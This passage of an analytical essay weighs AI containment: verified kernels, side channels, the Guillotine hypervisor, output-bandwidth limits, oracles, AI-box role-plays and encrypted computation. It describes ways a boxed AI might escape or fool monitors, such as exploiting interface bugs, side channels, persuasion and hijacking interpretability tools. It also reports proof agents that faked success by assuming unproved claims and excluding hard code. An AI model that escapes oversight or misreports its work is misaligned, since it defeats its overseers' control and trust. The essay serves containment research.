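| Devices don't overwrite the kernel's memory on their own | Graphics chips and network cards normally access memory directly, so their drivers need verifying too |
| The model includes every channel that can carry information | The Foundation writes: "We know this not to be the case" |

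Relying on a list like this is still much better than relying on an ordinary kernel, where any of millions of lines could be wrong. A team can review 340 lines of assembly by hand, and the Foundation notes that other research groups have verified such code. It also thinks a wrong assumption is much more likely to cause trouble than a mistake in the proof checker.

Even a perfect kernel can enforce only the permissions that someone has set. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a system that runs each AI agent and each of its tools in a separate compartment. The system cut the rate of successful attacks from 48% to 7% in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to hijack agents. The kernel blocked most attacks even when the attacker controlled the agent's code. But a kernel can't check whether an agent that is allowed to send email is sending the right email.

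### Bugs found in verified software

Random testing is an independent check on whether verification works. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a tool that generates random programs, translates each one with several compilers and compares the results. If one compiler's version gives a different result, that compiler is probably wrong. Over three years, the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. One widely distributed compiler produced a program that evaluated 1 as greater than 255.

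CompCert, a compiler with a proof that its translations preserve a program's meaning, did far better. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in its optimizing stages, although they found some in those of every other compiler they tested. They did find six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified part that first reads the program. Two more bugs arose because its formal description of the processor omitted a limit on the size of a certain number, but the next tool in the chain rejected the resulting code. CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the front end, and testing the early 2011 version for about six years of processor time revealed no wrong code.

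Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes in which several servers keep copies of the same data. The protocols that coordinate the servers are notoriously hard to get right, and all three systems had proofs that theirs were correct. After more than eight months, the team had found 16 bugs but none in the protocols:

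| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not guarantee that each request would take effect exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |

One of the 11 bugs let a client hide extra commands inside an ordinary request. The proof assumed that the connecting code would pass requests on faithfully, but that code did not.

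These results are encouraging about proofs, but they are rather worrying for containment because the code that connects verified software to the rest of the world also handles whatever a confined AI sends, and the AI can choose its messages to exploit the bugs. However, this code was usually only a few hundred lines long, and once Fonseca and colleagues knew where to look, they built a testing tool that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

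In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes a more recent case involving a verified version of zlib, a common data compression program. Random testing exposed a memory bug in the unverified software that the program needed in order to run.

### How AI has cut the cost of proofs

Proof checkers suit AI-written work unusually well, because they reject a wrong proof however convincing it looks. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models to suggest one proof step at a time and tested each suggestion with Isabelle, the checker that seL4 uses. Their system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. When people worked with it, the effort of writing proofs fell by 79.8% on average. But people had already stated the theorems, and much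 of the work in verification is deciding what to prove.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) have since used AI agents to help verify the whole of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. This took 102 days, including the time to build their method. Even if both worked on it every day, that is about 0.03 person-days per line, a sixteenth of the figure for seL4. The proof has 1.6 million lines, around 240 for each line of the kernel, but nobody has to read them.

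Their proof covers several things that the seL4 proofs assume work correctly, including the boot code, the assembly and direct memory access by a disk. It also allows for eight processor cores running at once. One of its results is close to what an AI box needs. If a user runs any unverified program in xv6's sandbox, the program can't corrupt the kernel or modify files it wasn't given access to. It can still print anything on the screen, though, and the proof doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

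The work found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official formal description of the processor. If that description is wrong, a proof based on it can be correct and still not apply to the real processor.

Other reports suggest that costs are falling quickly. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one researcher and a small group of AI agents spent five weeks building a chain of machine-checked software that reached down to a processor design, which was then sent for manufacture. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind another proof checker, quote Son Ho of Microsoft's cryptography team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." However, verified software was still too expensive for most companies, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026).

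*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large collection of security software that agents wrote and verified. For most of the collection, the proofs showed only that the programs would not fail while running, for example by reading the wrong memory, and not that they computed the right thing. Supervising the agents took roughly 20 to 40 times less human time than doing the work by hand would have, but that range comes from a single comparison, in which about six hours of supervision replaced six weeks of a junior developer's time.

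One agent swapped two items in the formula for an encryption key. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order, and the mistake was found only when the program tried to communicate with an existing one. Another time, an agent that couldn't prove something told the checker to assume it and reported success. Philipp banned this, and the agent began excluding difficult code from the proof instead.

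Human reviewers caught these evasions, but they might miss subtler ones from a more capable agent. A team that used AI to verify a box would have to read the specification and every assumption very carefully. That is a substantial job, since even the simplest specification of seL4 is about 3,000 lines, for some 10,000 lines of C, according to He and colleagues. The team should also run the finished proof through a second, independent checker, because a hostile AI might look for a bug in the first.

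The case against boxing is weaker than it was in 2009 because proofs have become cheaper. Any company that can train a large AI model can probably now afford to verify a small kernel, a release test and the code that handles an encryption key. The rest of an ordinary data center, including the graphics drivers, would probably still take much more work to verify.

### Why a correct program can still leak

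A proof about a program relies on a model of the computer that runs it. The model usually describes the contents of memory and how each instruction changes them, but not how long the instructions take, how much heat they produce or what radio waves the wires give off.

A program that always gives the right answer can be proved correct even if it takes slightly longer when a digit of a secret key is 1 than when it is 0. But anyone who can time the program precisely may be able to work out the key. This is a **side channel**, an unintended physical or timing effect that carries information. Philipp's team used testing tools to check for such timing differences because its proofs couldn't detect them.

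The seL4 proofs have the same gap, because they cover information that passes through the kernel's stored data but not information in the timing of events. Closing it requires help from chipmakers. Sison explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the effort to prove seL4 free of timing leaks depends entirely on a new contract between hardware and software that specifies what the processor must guarantee.

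Side channels could help a boxed AI obtain secrets, such as a password that its supervising software handles. Since 2018 researchers have disclosed a series of processor flaws that let programs on the same chip read each other's data, even though the operating system isolated them correctly. A proof about the operating system would not have revealed these flaws unless the proof's model of the processor included them.

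The AI could also send information out through a side channel. Researchers have repeatedly shown that software on a computer with no network connection can signal to a nearby receiver. But an escape this way needs both a receiver and someone or something to act on the message. For an AI with no accomplice outside, this seems a much less promising way out than a bug in the sandbox.

### The 131-B2 cipher machine

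The wartime 131-B2 cipher machine, which leaked its messages to an oscilloscope at Bell Labs, shows how long it can take to close a side channel. According to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology, the machine mixed each five-bit character of a message with five random bits from a tape that served as its one-time pad. The proof that this gives perfect secrecy is correct, but it covers only the bits, not the electrical switches that mixed them.

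NSA's *TEMPEST*, a formerly secret article, reports that Bell then told the Army's Signal Corps about the leak, but that the officers doubted anyone could exploit it outside a laboratory. So Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, across the road and about 80 feet from one of the Corps' cipher centers, and recorded its signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had about 75% of the text. (Jeffrey Friedman wrote the article in 1972, according to *The Discovery of TEMPEST* (Schneier, 2009).)

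Within about six months, Bell had found three ways the signals escaped and built a modified machine with shielding and filters. The Signal Corps rejected it because it overheated, was hard to maintain and made the controls hard to reach. Instead, the Corps told commanders to control a zone 100 feet across around each cipher center. After the war, people forgot the problem. The CIA rediscovered it in 1951 by reading messages from the same model a quarter of a mile down its signal line.

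Later fixes were often incomplete. Filters worked fairly well on signals carried by wires but did nothing about those that traveled through the air. Engineers modified teletypewriters to give off one electrical spike per character instead of five, but the spike's size varied with the character, so analysts could still tell which character it was. The NSA then found that sound could also reveal messages. By its own account, it discovered new leaks faster than it learned to suppress them.

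This history also shows the limits of an air gap, which cuts the network connection but not the power supply. The NSA found that signals from machines of this kind could travel a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes. The operators of an AI box can also use shielding, filters and distance, and they are better placed than a wartime army because they can choose a remote site and don't have to move the equipment. Encrypting the AI's whole computation would give more protection, since the emissions would look the same whatever the AI was thinking.

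### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer built to hold a dangerous AI. On ordinary cloud computers, a program called a hypervisor keeps the virtual machines apart but shares processor cores and memory with them, which creates side channels. Guillotine would give the AI and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wires running from the AI's cores to the hypervisor's memory. Many kinds of side channel therefore couldn't arise, whatever the software did.

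The hypervisor could pause the AI at any moment, read its memory, run it one step at a time or cut its power. The AI could reach a network, a disk or a graphics chip only by placing a request in a small area of shared memory, where the hypervisor would inspect it. This is almost the opposite of homomorphic encryption, which protects the outside world by hiding the computation from everybody, including people who might want to monitor it.

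If something looked wrong, the system could move through six levels of isolation:

| Level | What happens to the AI |
|---|---|
| Standard | It can use its permitted inputs and outputs, under supervision |
| Probation | The operators restrict its inputs and outputs or record more of what it does |
| Severed | It loses all inputs and outputs, but the hypervisor can still examine it |
| Offline | The machine shuts down and disconnects its network and power cables |
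| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so people have to replace them before a restart |
| Immolation | The system destroys the machine and the equipment around it, for example by fire or flooding |

The software could tighten the isolation but never loosen it. Seven administrators could also change it, with five votes needed to loosen it and three to tighten it. An AI that had won over four of them still couldn't get itself released or stop the other three from shutting it down. If the hypervisor and the administrators' console lost contact, the machine would go offline automatically.

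Guillotine is a design, and building it would require new processors. Mickens and colleagues say the hypervisor's software, the chips, the physical safeguards and the program that detects misbehavior must all work, and they also partly trust the administrators. They recommend formally verifying the hypervisor, which should be simpler than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to share cores among different customers.

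Graphics chips may make this harder. They do most of a large model's arithmetic, and in this design the hypervisor operates them for the AI. The hypervisor would therefore need its own software to control them, and that software would have to handle requests the AI writes. The trusted base could become much larger than seL4 unless someone designed a much simpler graphics chip to go with the new processor.

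The misbehavior detector is a harder problem. Cutting the cables helps only if the detector or an administrator notices the danger in time, and the paper treats the detector as a black box that someone else will supply. A team could prove that the hypervisor shows the detector everything it should and always acts on its verdicts, but proving that the verdicts are right would require a specification of dangerous behavior, which nobody has.

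## Why a useful box needs an output, and what can pass through it

Encryption, verified code and separate hardware guard against unintended openings in the box. But the operators also have to make one opening deliberately, because an AI sealed in concrete would be safe but useless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this opening defeats the purpose of the box, since an AI can do harm through any channel that lets it do good.

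On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who hopes to get miraculous new technology from it. People couldn't have invented this technology themselves, so Alice will almost certainly have to carry out many steps that she doesn't fully understand. In effect, she becomes the AI's arms and legs. Yudkowsky and Soares think a smart enough AI could probably talk Alice into anything, but their argument works even if she is impossible to persuade, because the danger lies in what she builds.

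Their conclusion that you lose the safety as soon as you use the AI seems hasty. How much safety the operators lose depends on how much output they allow and whether they can check it. An AI that may only report the factors of a number has far less influence than one that designs machinery for Alice.

Lysandre Terrisse would let no output leave the box. When a commenter on *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* asked why anyone would run an AI whose output nobody could see, Terrisse replied that running a superintelligence is never useful, and that the box is there in case somebody runs one anyway. A sealed box would then be a kind of insurance, but a company that has spent a fortune on an AI will probably want more than that.

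Yudkowsky and Soares also think the debate has become rather quaint, because developers won't box their AIs. Companies connect them to the internet, let them run code and give them access to people's email, because an AI that can do more brings in more revenue. Matthew Green also argues that a working agent needs information. A company that limited this access, or slowed its AI down by encrypting it, would risk losing customers to a less careful competitor.

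This is a fair description of the products that companies sell. It fits testing less well, because developers do run new models in restricted environments before releasing them, which is when Babcock and colleagues wanted containment. But even a test has an output, because the researchers need to see the results.

### AIs that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom studied ways of controlling one in *Thinking inside the box* (2012) and found considerable challenges even in this narrow approach. Armstrong's shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, concludes that oracles are "not particularly safe" but strictly safer than AIs that can act freely. An oracle might persuade people to release it or give them a technology with a hidden flaw. It might also become so important to the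 economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

Armstrong still prefers oracles, partly because people could agree on what a safe one would do. Libertarians and communists would want an AI that acts on its own to have very different values, but both would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately.

As one check, Armstrong proposes asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and then verifying a random selection of the answers. The oracle must not know beforehand which answers people will verify. Checking a thousand answers would give a good estimate of how often the oracle lies, but could easily miss a rare lie. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, a check of 1,000 would find nothing about 90% of the time.

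Accuracy is also a less harmless goal than it sounds, because a prediction can make itself come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with invented companies whose profits depend partly on what an oracle predicts. Once a prediction is public, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody heard a prediction:

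| Published prediction | 70% of 6 | 60% of the prediction | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

An oracle rewarded for being right would predict 10.5. If several predictions could each come true once people heard them, the oracle could choose the future it preferred without saying anything false.

Their remedy is the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, it gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone and later rewards the oracle for accuracy. Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer, which in this example is 6. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way, its error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones, because publishing them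 changed the profits.

A forecast of what would happen if the forecast were never made can still be very useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions they can use to prevent the predicted events.

But the counterfactual oracle works only if the AI wants the reward and can't manipulate the system that awards it. This gives up an attraction of boxing, which was that a box would contain an AI regardless of its goals. The oracle design could be a good second layer of protection for an AI whose training had mostly worked, but it would do little against one with unknown goals.

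### Counting the bits

Limiting the amount of output works regardless of the AI's goals. If the AI may send n bits, it can choose among 2ⁿ messages, and each additional bit doubles that number. The table counts eight bits per character of text, as Terrisse does.

| Output | Bits | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| A yes or no from a release test | 1 | 2 |
| One answer from a list of 32 | 5 | 32 |
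| 32 characters of text | 256 | About 10⁷⁷ |
| A page of 3,000 characters | 24,000 | About 10⁷²²⁵ |
| 8,192 characters, or nearly three such pages | 65,536 | About 10¹⁹⁷²⁸ |

The commenter on Terrisse's post suggested that 65,536 bits might be too few to persuade anyone to free the AI. Terrisse thought they would be "way more than enough", and expected even 256 to be too many if people examined them thoroughly. Terrisse mentioned the Arecibo message, a 1,679-bit picture that astronomers beamed into space in 1974. Terrisse wouldn't approve of anyone building a superintelligence even with an output of zero bits, because the box itself might fail.

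These limits are guesses, since nobody has data on how much a superintelligence could do with a short message. "Boil the sample for five minutes" has 32 characters, which is 256 bits at eight bits per character. It is hard to see how anything that short could talk a wary reader into opening a box, but it could easily be a harmful instruction if the reader trusted it. With a more efficient code, 256 bits would hold a considerably longer sentence.

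If an AI's output is very small, people can think through every possible message beforehand. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such an AI a low-bandwidth oracle. Its operators list the allowed answers, such as the names of companies on a stock exchange, and leave out any that might lead to the AI's release. A team could discuss 32 answers one by one in an afternoon, but could never get through 10⁷⁷.

You can also put an upper limit on how much the AI gains by choosing the message. Suppose a random number generator secretly replaced the AI and picked one of the 2ⁿ messages, and the operators reacted as if the AI had sent it. If the chance of disaster is then p, the real AI can raise it to at most 2ⁿ × p, because the generator would pick the worst message once in every 2ⁿ tries on average. With one bit, the AI is at most twice as dangerous as a coin toss. With 20 bits, it might turn a one-in-a-million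 risk into a near certainty, so the limit no longer gives any protection.

A one-bit output is therefore reassuring only if the operators could safely act on either answer. That is true when they are choosing between two harmless experiments, but not when they are deciding whether to start a reactor that the AI designed. Keeping the verdict short also adds little safety to Christiano's release test, because after a yes the operators decrypt a much longer message.

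The operators also have to count everything the AI can vary, including when it answers. If it can choose any second of a ten-minute run, it has 600 options, so its timing can carry more than nine bits. In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano closes this channel with a filter that accepts messages only during a fixed period, such as ten minutes, and always reports exactly when that period ends.

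Short answers that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust any message of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 possible combinations, and the oracles might cooperate to produce a dangerous one. Even a single oracle can do this if it cares about more than its next reward. The danger goes away if the operators can verify the first half and finish with the first oracle before they start the second, but half an answer is often impossible to verify.

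### Answers that a program can check

Two messages of the same length can require very different amounts of trust. If an AI reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97, you can check this by multiplying the two numbers, without trusting the AI. If it recommends a change to a country's banking laws, you may not know for years whether the advice was good, and by then it may be too late to undo the harm.

A correct answer can still carry a message. Every whole number above 1 has only one set of prime factors, but the AI can list them in any order. Ten different primes have 3,628,800 possible orders, so their order can carry nearly 22 bits. The operators can prevent this by requiring the AI to list the factors from smallest to largest. The AI can then only give the one acceptable answer or fail to give it.

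Most interesting problems have many valid answers. A mathematical proof can use different names for its variables, prove its intermediate results in a different order or take an unnecessary detour. If 100 of its lines could each be written in two ways, the AI could hide 100 bits in a correct proof. In general, an AI that can choose among k valid answers can hide log₂ k bits in its choice, however strict the checking program is.

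Christiano wanted to remove this choice. In the post, each AI is a genie that would rather be released into another world than destroyed, and cares more about that than about harming humanity. The owner promises to release any genie that solves the problem and destroy any that fails. Christiano's main example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was unproved at the time. Even a valid proof might also contain a threat, so the filter withholds every proof and reports only whether it is valid.

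The owner can still recover a whole proof by asking a series of genies:

1. Ask one genie after another for a proof of length 1, then 2, then 3, until one succeeds.
2. Ask a new genie for a proof of that length that begins with 0. If it fails, ask another for one that begins with 1.
3. Fix that digit and go on to the next, until the whole proof is known.

If every genie does its best, the owner gets the shortest proof the genies could find, with ties broken alphabetically, so no genie has picked it. A more elaborate version needs only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long.

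A genie can't fake a valid proof, but it can pretend it failed to find one. Suppose there are two valid proofs, one beginning with 0 and the other with 1. By refusing to produce the first, a genie can steer the search to the second. Commenters argued that very intelligent genies could predict one another's behavior and coordinate such refusals without communicating, so together they could still choose which proof is produced.

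Christiano replied that no genie would sacrifice itself, because the others could offer it nothing that it valued more than its own release. But to rely on this, the owner would have to prove what a rational agent would do, and Christiano conceded that nobody knew how. For instance, a genie might suspect that it was in a simulation and act to gain a reward outside it. Christiano later added to the post that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

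Problems with only one acceptable answer don't have this difficulty, because refusals can't steer the search towards a different one. Operators could also ask whether a proof exists and never read it. One commenter asked what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would offer beyond assuming it was true. Others replied that the methods mathematicians develop for such a proof are often worth more than the result, but a one-bit answer would leave those methods inside the box.

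The checking program must also be sound. In the same discussion, a commenter estimated that very good code had about one error per million lines, then revised this to one per 10,000 after seeing some evidence. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have about a 90% chance of containing no errors. Another commenter wrongly claimed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure checker impossible. The theorem shows that some statements can't be proved or disproved within a given system, which is a problem for a program that searches for proofs but not for one that only checks them.

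The medicines and machines that developers hope for are harder to check than a factorization but easier to check than a piece of advice. A five-year clinical trial can show that a drug cures a disease and has no serious side effects in that time, but it won't reveal an effect that begins in the tenth year. Christiano also raises the possibility that almost every cure for cancer might wipe out humanity, in which case preventing the AI from choosing which cure came out wouldn't help.

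Comparison can help when people can't check an oracle's answer directly. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking the oracle which of several research projects will do best, funding that project and a random one, and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. This gives the oracle a reason to choose well if it cares about the reward. But the reward depends only on how successful the projects look to the people judging them, and a dangerous technology could look very successful.

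### The AI-box role-plays

People who read what an AI writes become part of the trusted base. In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to show how weak a part they are by playing a boxed AI in a private online chat. Someone who had said that no AI could ever talk them into releasing it played the gatekeeper.

Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules after the second game:

- The conversation lasts at least two hours, and the gatekeeper has to keep taking part.
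- The gatekeeper may resist in any way, including by simply saying no every time.
- The AI wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let it out. A trick that gets them to type the right words doesn't count.
- The person playing the AI may not offer the other player money or any other real-world inducement.
- Neither player reveals anything but the result unless both agree.

The first gatekeeper, Nathan Russell, stood to win $10 by keeping the AI in, and the second, David McFadzean, stood to win $20, but both let it out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes. He won the first and lost the other two, which matches Armstrong's total of three wins in five.

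Other people have had mixed results. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the AI and once as the gatekeeper. Tuxedage also played the AI in two other games, for money, and lost both.

These results show that some people who were confident they could say no for two hours failed to do so, but the results are very weak evidence of how often that would happen. Even if Yudkowsky's five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was far from random, because he chose people who already took the idea of a superhuman AI seriously. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

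The secrecy makes the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wanted it so that nobody could read a transcript and decide they would have resisted, but it also means nobody else can judge whether the winning arguments would work on a real gatekeeper. Someone may let a pretend AI out because the story has become interesting, and loses $10 by doing so. A real gatekeeper would have much more to lose, but could also be offered much more. One gatekeeper who lost a higher-stakes game had tried to ignore the money, and doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who really cared about winning it.

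In other ways, the games made things too hard for the AI. Its player was human and usually had a few hours, whereas a superhuman AI might have months and could study its keepers. The rules also didn't count it as a win if the gatekeeper accepted a blueprint that a real AI could use to get free, which is the danger Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate with Alice.

The output was also much larger than a careful box would allow. One of the games that Tuxedage lost ran to about 13,000 words, which is more than 600,000 bits for the two players together, at six characters a word including spaces. A gatekeeper who saw only a yes or no would receive one bit. Splitting the decision among several people might also help. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers but didn't have time to do so.

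### Inspection as another channel

Operators who distrust an AI's answers may want to see how it arrived at them. Homomorphic encryption prevents this while the AI is running. Operators can study an unencrypted AI, but whatever they learn by looking inside is also an output, and the AI may be able to influence it.

*The leakproof singularity* (2009) describes a talk in which the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a kind of one-way glass. Researchers would create the AI inside a simulated world and watch it, but give it no information from outside, so it couldn't see how they reacted. Without that feedback, the AI would find it much harder to work out what influences them. But the researchers would still react to what they saw, and if they adjusted the AI afterwards, its next version might infer something about them from the changes.

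Thane Ruthenis goes further in *Interpretability Tools Are an Attack Channel* (2022), arguing that a superintelligence could arrange its own thoughts so that reading them triggers a bug in the interpretability tool and gives the AI control of it. Such a tool is a program that examines the numbers inside a neural network to find out what the network is doing, so its input comes from the AI. Researchers have already done something comparable by making a strand of DNA that attacked the computer reading it.

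The consequences would depend on what the tool can access. If the tool runs on an ordinary computer, the AI could take over that computer. If developers use the tool to correct the AI automatically during training, it can change the AI's internal numbers, so an AI that controlled the tool could rewrite itself. Ruthenis concludes that developers must get an AI's goals right before it becomes superintelligent, because afterwards they couldn't safely use any tool on it.

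A commenter replied that a narrow, well-defined interface with no security flaws is entirely feasible and much easier to secure than the AI or its training environment. For example, the tool might do nothing but cut the power if it detects a particular kind of plan. Ruthenis agreed that this was fairly secure but thought a superintelligence would keep the tool from detecting the plan.

The commenter seems right about the risk of escape, at least for simple tools. A program that multiplies a fixed list of numbers and reports a single score has very little code to attack, and a team could probably verify all of it. A tool that turns the AI's thoughts into pages of readable text is much more complicated, and it also lets the AI reach a human reader through that text. Ruthenis's answer is about a different failure, in which the tool stays secure but misses the danger. That failure leaves the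 world no worse off than having no tool, unless people trust the tool enough to relax their other precautions.

Others objected that the argument applies only to an extremely capable AI. One pointed out that human-level AI might already be a serious threat, although people are nowhere near clever enough to hide an attack in their own thoughts. Inspection could therefore be valuable for the systems that come first. Ruthenis accepted that the argument applies only above some threshold of capability, but warned that developers might not notice when an AI crossed it.

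*The defender's advantage of interpretability* weighs the benefits of inspecting an AI against the risks. Inspection is most likely to do harm when the tool reveals little for the amount of access it gives, the AI is very capable and the box has weak security. So a developer with a poorly secured box should improve the box before adding more ways to look inside it.

The operators could also combine encryption with inspection by running both the AI and the tool under homomorphic encryption. They would decrypt only the tool's findings, on a separate computer with no network connection. Ruthenis agreed that this would shrink the attack surface dramatically. But the AI could still take over the tool inside the encryption and make it report the reassuring findings the operators hoped to see. Another commenter dismissed the idea, saying homomorphic encryption would not be practical for AI in time.

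One proposal in the discussion is to catch an AI before it can corrupt the inspection. Researchers would start with a model too handicapped to function, then remove the handicap in small steps and measure the model's performance at each one. If it does worse than expected from the earlier steps, it may be hiding what it can do, and they can stop. This relies on abilities growing smoothly enough to predict, and a sudden jump could take the model past the dangerous point between two measurements.

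## What encrypted computation costs

Encrypting an AI's whole computation makes it much slower. *FHE can't save us*, first published in 2024 and since revised, puts the slowdown at between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times and concludes that boxing a powerful AI this way is infeasible. A computation that normally takes one second would take about 17 minutes at the low end of that range and more than 11 days at the high end.

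### Where the slowdown comes from

Encrypted data takes up far more space. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs language models on encrypted questions using the CKKS scheme. A full-size ciphertext in this system can hold 32,768 numbers and takes up about 24 million bytes, or roughly 720 bytes for a number that would normally need two.

Each step of the original program also becomes many steps. CKKS can only add numbers, multiply them and shift them around within a ciphertext. It can't directly divide or pick the largest of several numbers, so programmers approximate such functions with long series of additions and multiplications. Every shift, and every multiplication of two ciphertexts, also needs an extra procedure that uses helper keys called evaluation keys. For machine learning, these keys typically take up 10 to 50 gigabytes.

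The third overhead is bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext that has nearly used up the multiplications it can take. Jayashankar and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta with eight billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Reading a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took 5,890 refreshes. At 14.5 milliseconds each on Nvidia's B200 chip, they would account for about 85 of the 241 seconds that the whole job took. The share can be much higher, and *Theodosian* (2025) gives 73% for a small image-recognition network.

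### Whether the cost grows exponentially

*FHE can't save us* also gives a formula in which the time is proportional to λ⁴ × 2ᴸ, where λ is the security level and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. Each additional step would double the time. Training an AI takes an enormous number of successive steps, so if the formula were right, no conceivable hardware would be fast enough.

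The formula is wrong for FHE with bootstrapping. Bootstrapping lets the evaluator keep the ciphertexts the same size, so the total computation grows with the number of operations. Without it, ciphertexts in the whole-number scheme would have to grow exponentially with the depth of the computation to make room for the noise.

Measurements confirm this. Llama 3 8B passes its data through 32 similar blocks in a row. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 10.6 seconds for one encrypted block on Nvidia's H100 chip. At that rate, 32 blocks would take 339 seconds, which is close to the 370 seconds Jayashankar and colleagues measured for the whole model on the same type of chip. If each block added only one step to the depth, and each step doubled the running time, the model would need more than 700 years.

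The estimated slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times could still be right without the formula, but one of the post's examples falls outside that range. Multiplying two encrypted 32-bit numbers supposedly takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds normally, which is a slowdown of around a billion times. That seems to be the time for a single multiplication done by itself. A neural network does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, so it can process all the numbers in a ciphertext together, which reduces the time per number.

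### Encrypted language models in 2025 and 2026

Several groups have run Llama 3 8B on encrypted prompts of about 128 tokens. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 of the model's blocks on a single H100 with their open-source system, Themis. The table gives the times two other groups measured for reading the prompt, before the model writes an answer.

| Group | Hardware | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
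| Jayashankar and colleagues | One H100 | 370 |
| You and colleagues | One H100 | 94.5 |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | Eight B200s | 43 |
| You and colleagues | Eight H100s | 25.3 |
| You and colleagues | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 |

Without encryption, one H100 needs about 0.03 seconds, so encryption slowed a single chip by a factor of around 12,000 for Jayashankar and colleagues and 3,000 for You and colleagues. Almost all of that improvement came from a better algorithm, since You and colleagues' software was no faster on one H100 when it ran the same algorithm as Jayashankar's.

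Progress on BERT-Base, an older and smaller language model, has been even faster. A system published in 2025 took 602 seconds for an encrypted run on one A100 chip. Without new hardware, Jayashankar and colleagues cut this to 66 seconds, and You and colleagues cut it to 24.6 seconds.

Writing an answer takes longer because the model produces it one token at a time. On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that answers encrypted prompts. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds on eight B200s and then writes about two tokens per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens per second and a limit of 513 tokens for the prompt and answer together. Five seconds on eight chips is 40 seconds of chip time, about 2,000 times what one B200 needs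 for an unencrypted prompt of the same length.

The lower end of the estimate is about right for the best systems of this kind, and a million now looks far too high. But these systems were built for privacy and encrypt only the user's question, leaving the model's weights readable on the server. Hal, the AI in Christiano's scheme, would consist largely of its weights, so the operators would have to encrypt those too. Otherwise anyone who broke into the server could copy Hal and run it without a box.

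Encrypting the weights would require more computation and storage. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes more work than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. The weights of Llama 3 8B take up 112 terabytes in the form that encrypted computation needs. Jayashankar and colleagues compressed them to less than one terabyte by using regular patterns in the unencrypted data, which encryption would hide. A box would therefore probably run slower than the published timings suggest, perhaps much slower.

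Encrypted training is at a much earlier stage. In *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an existing model with one billion weights. They encrypted the training data but not the original model, and the data owner had to take part throughout. Training a large model from scratch, with everything encrypted and without outside help, is a far bigger job.

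### Chips built for encrypted computing

In early 2026, Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip that does only FHE. It is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor at seven common operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully-encrypted data without decrypting it*. The server processor was also doing encrypted work, so these figures don't show how much slower Heracles is than ordinary computation on unencrypted data.

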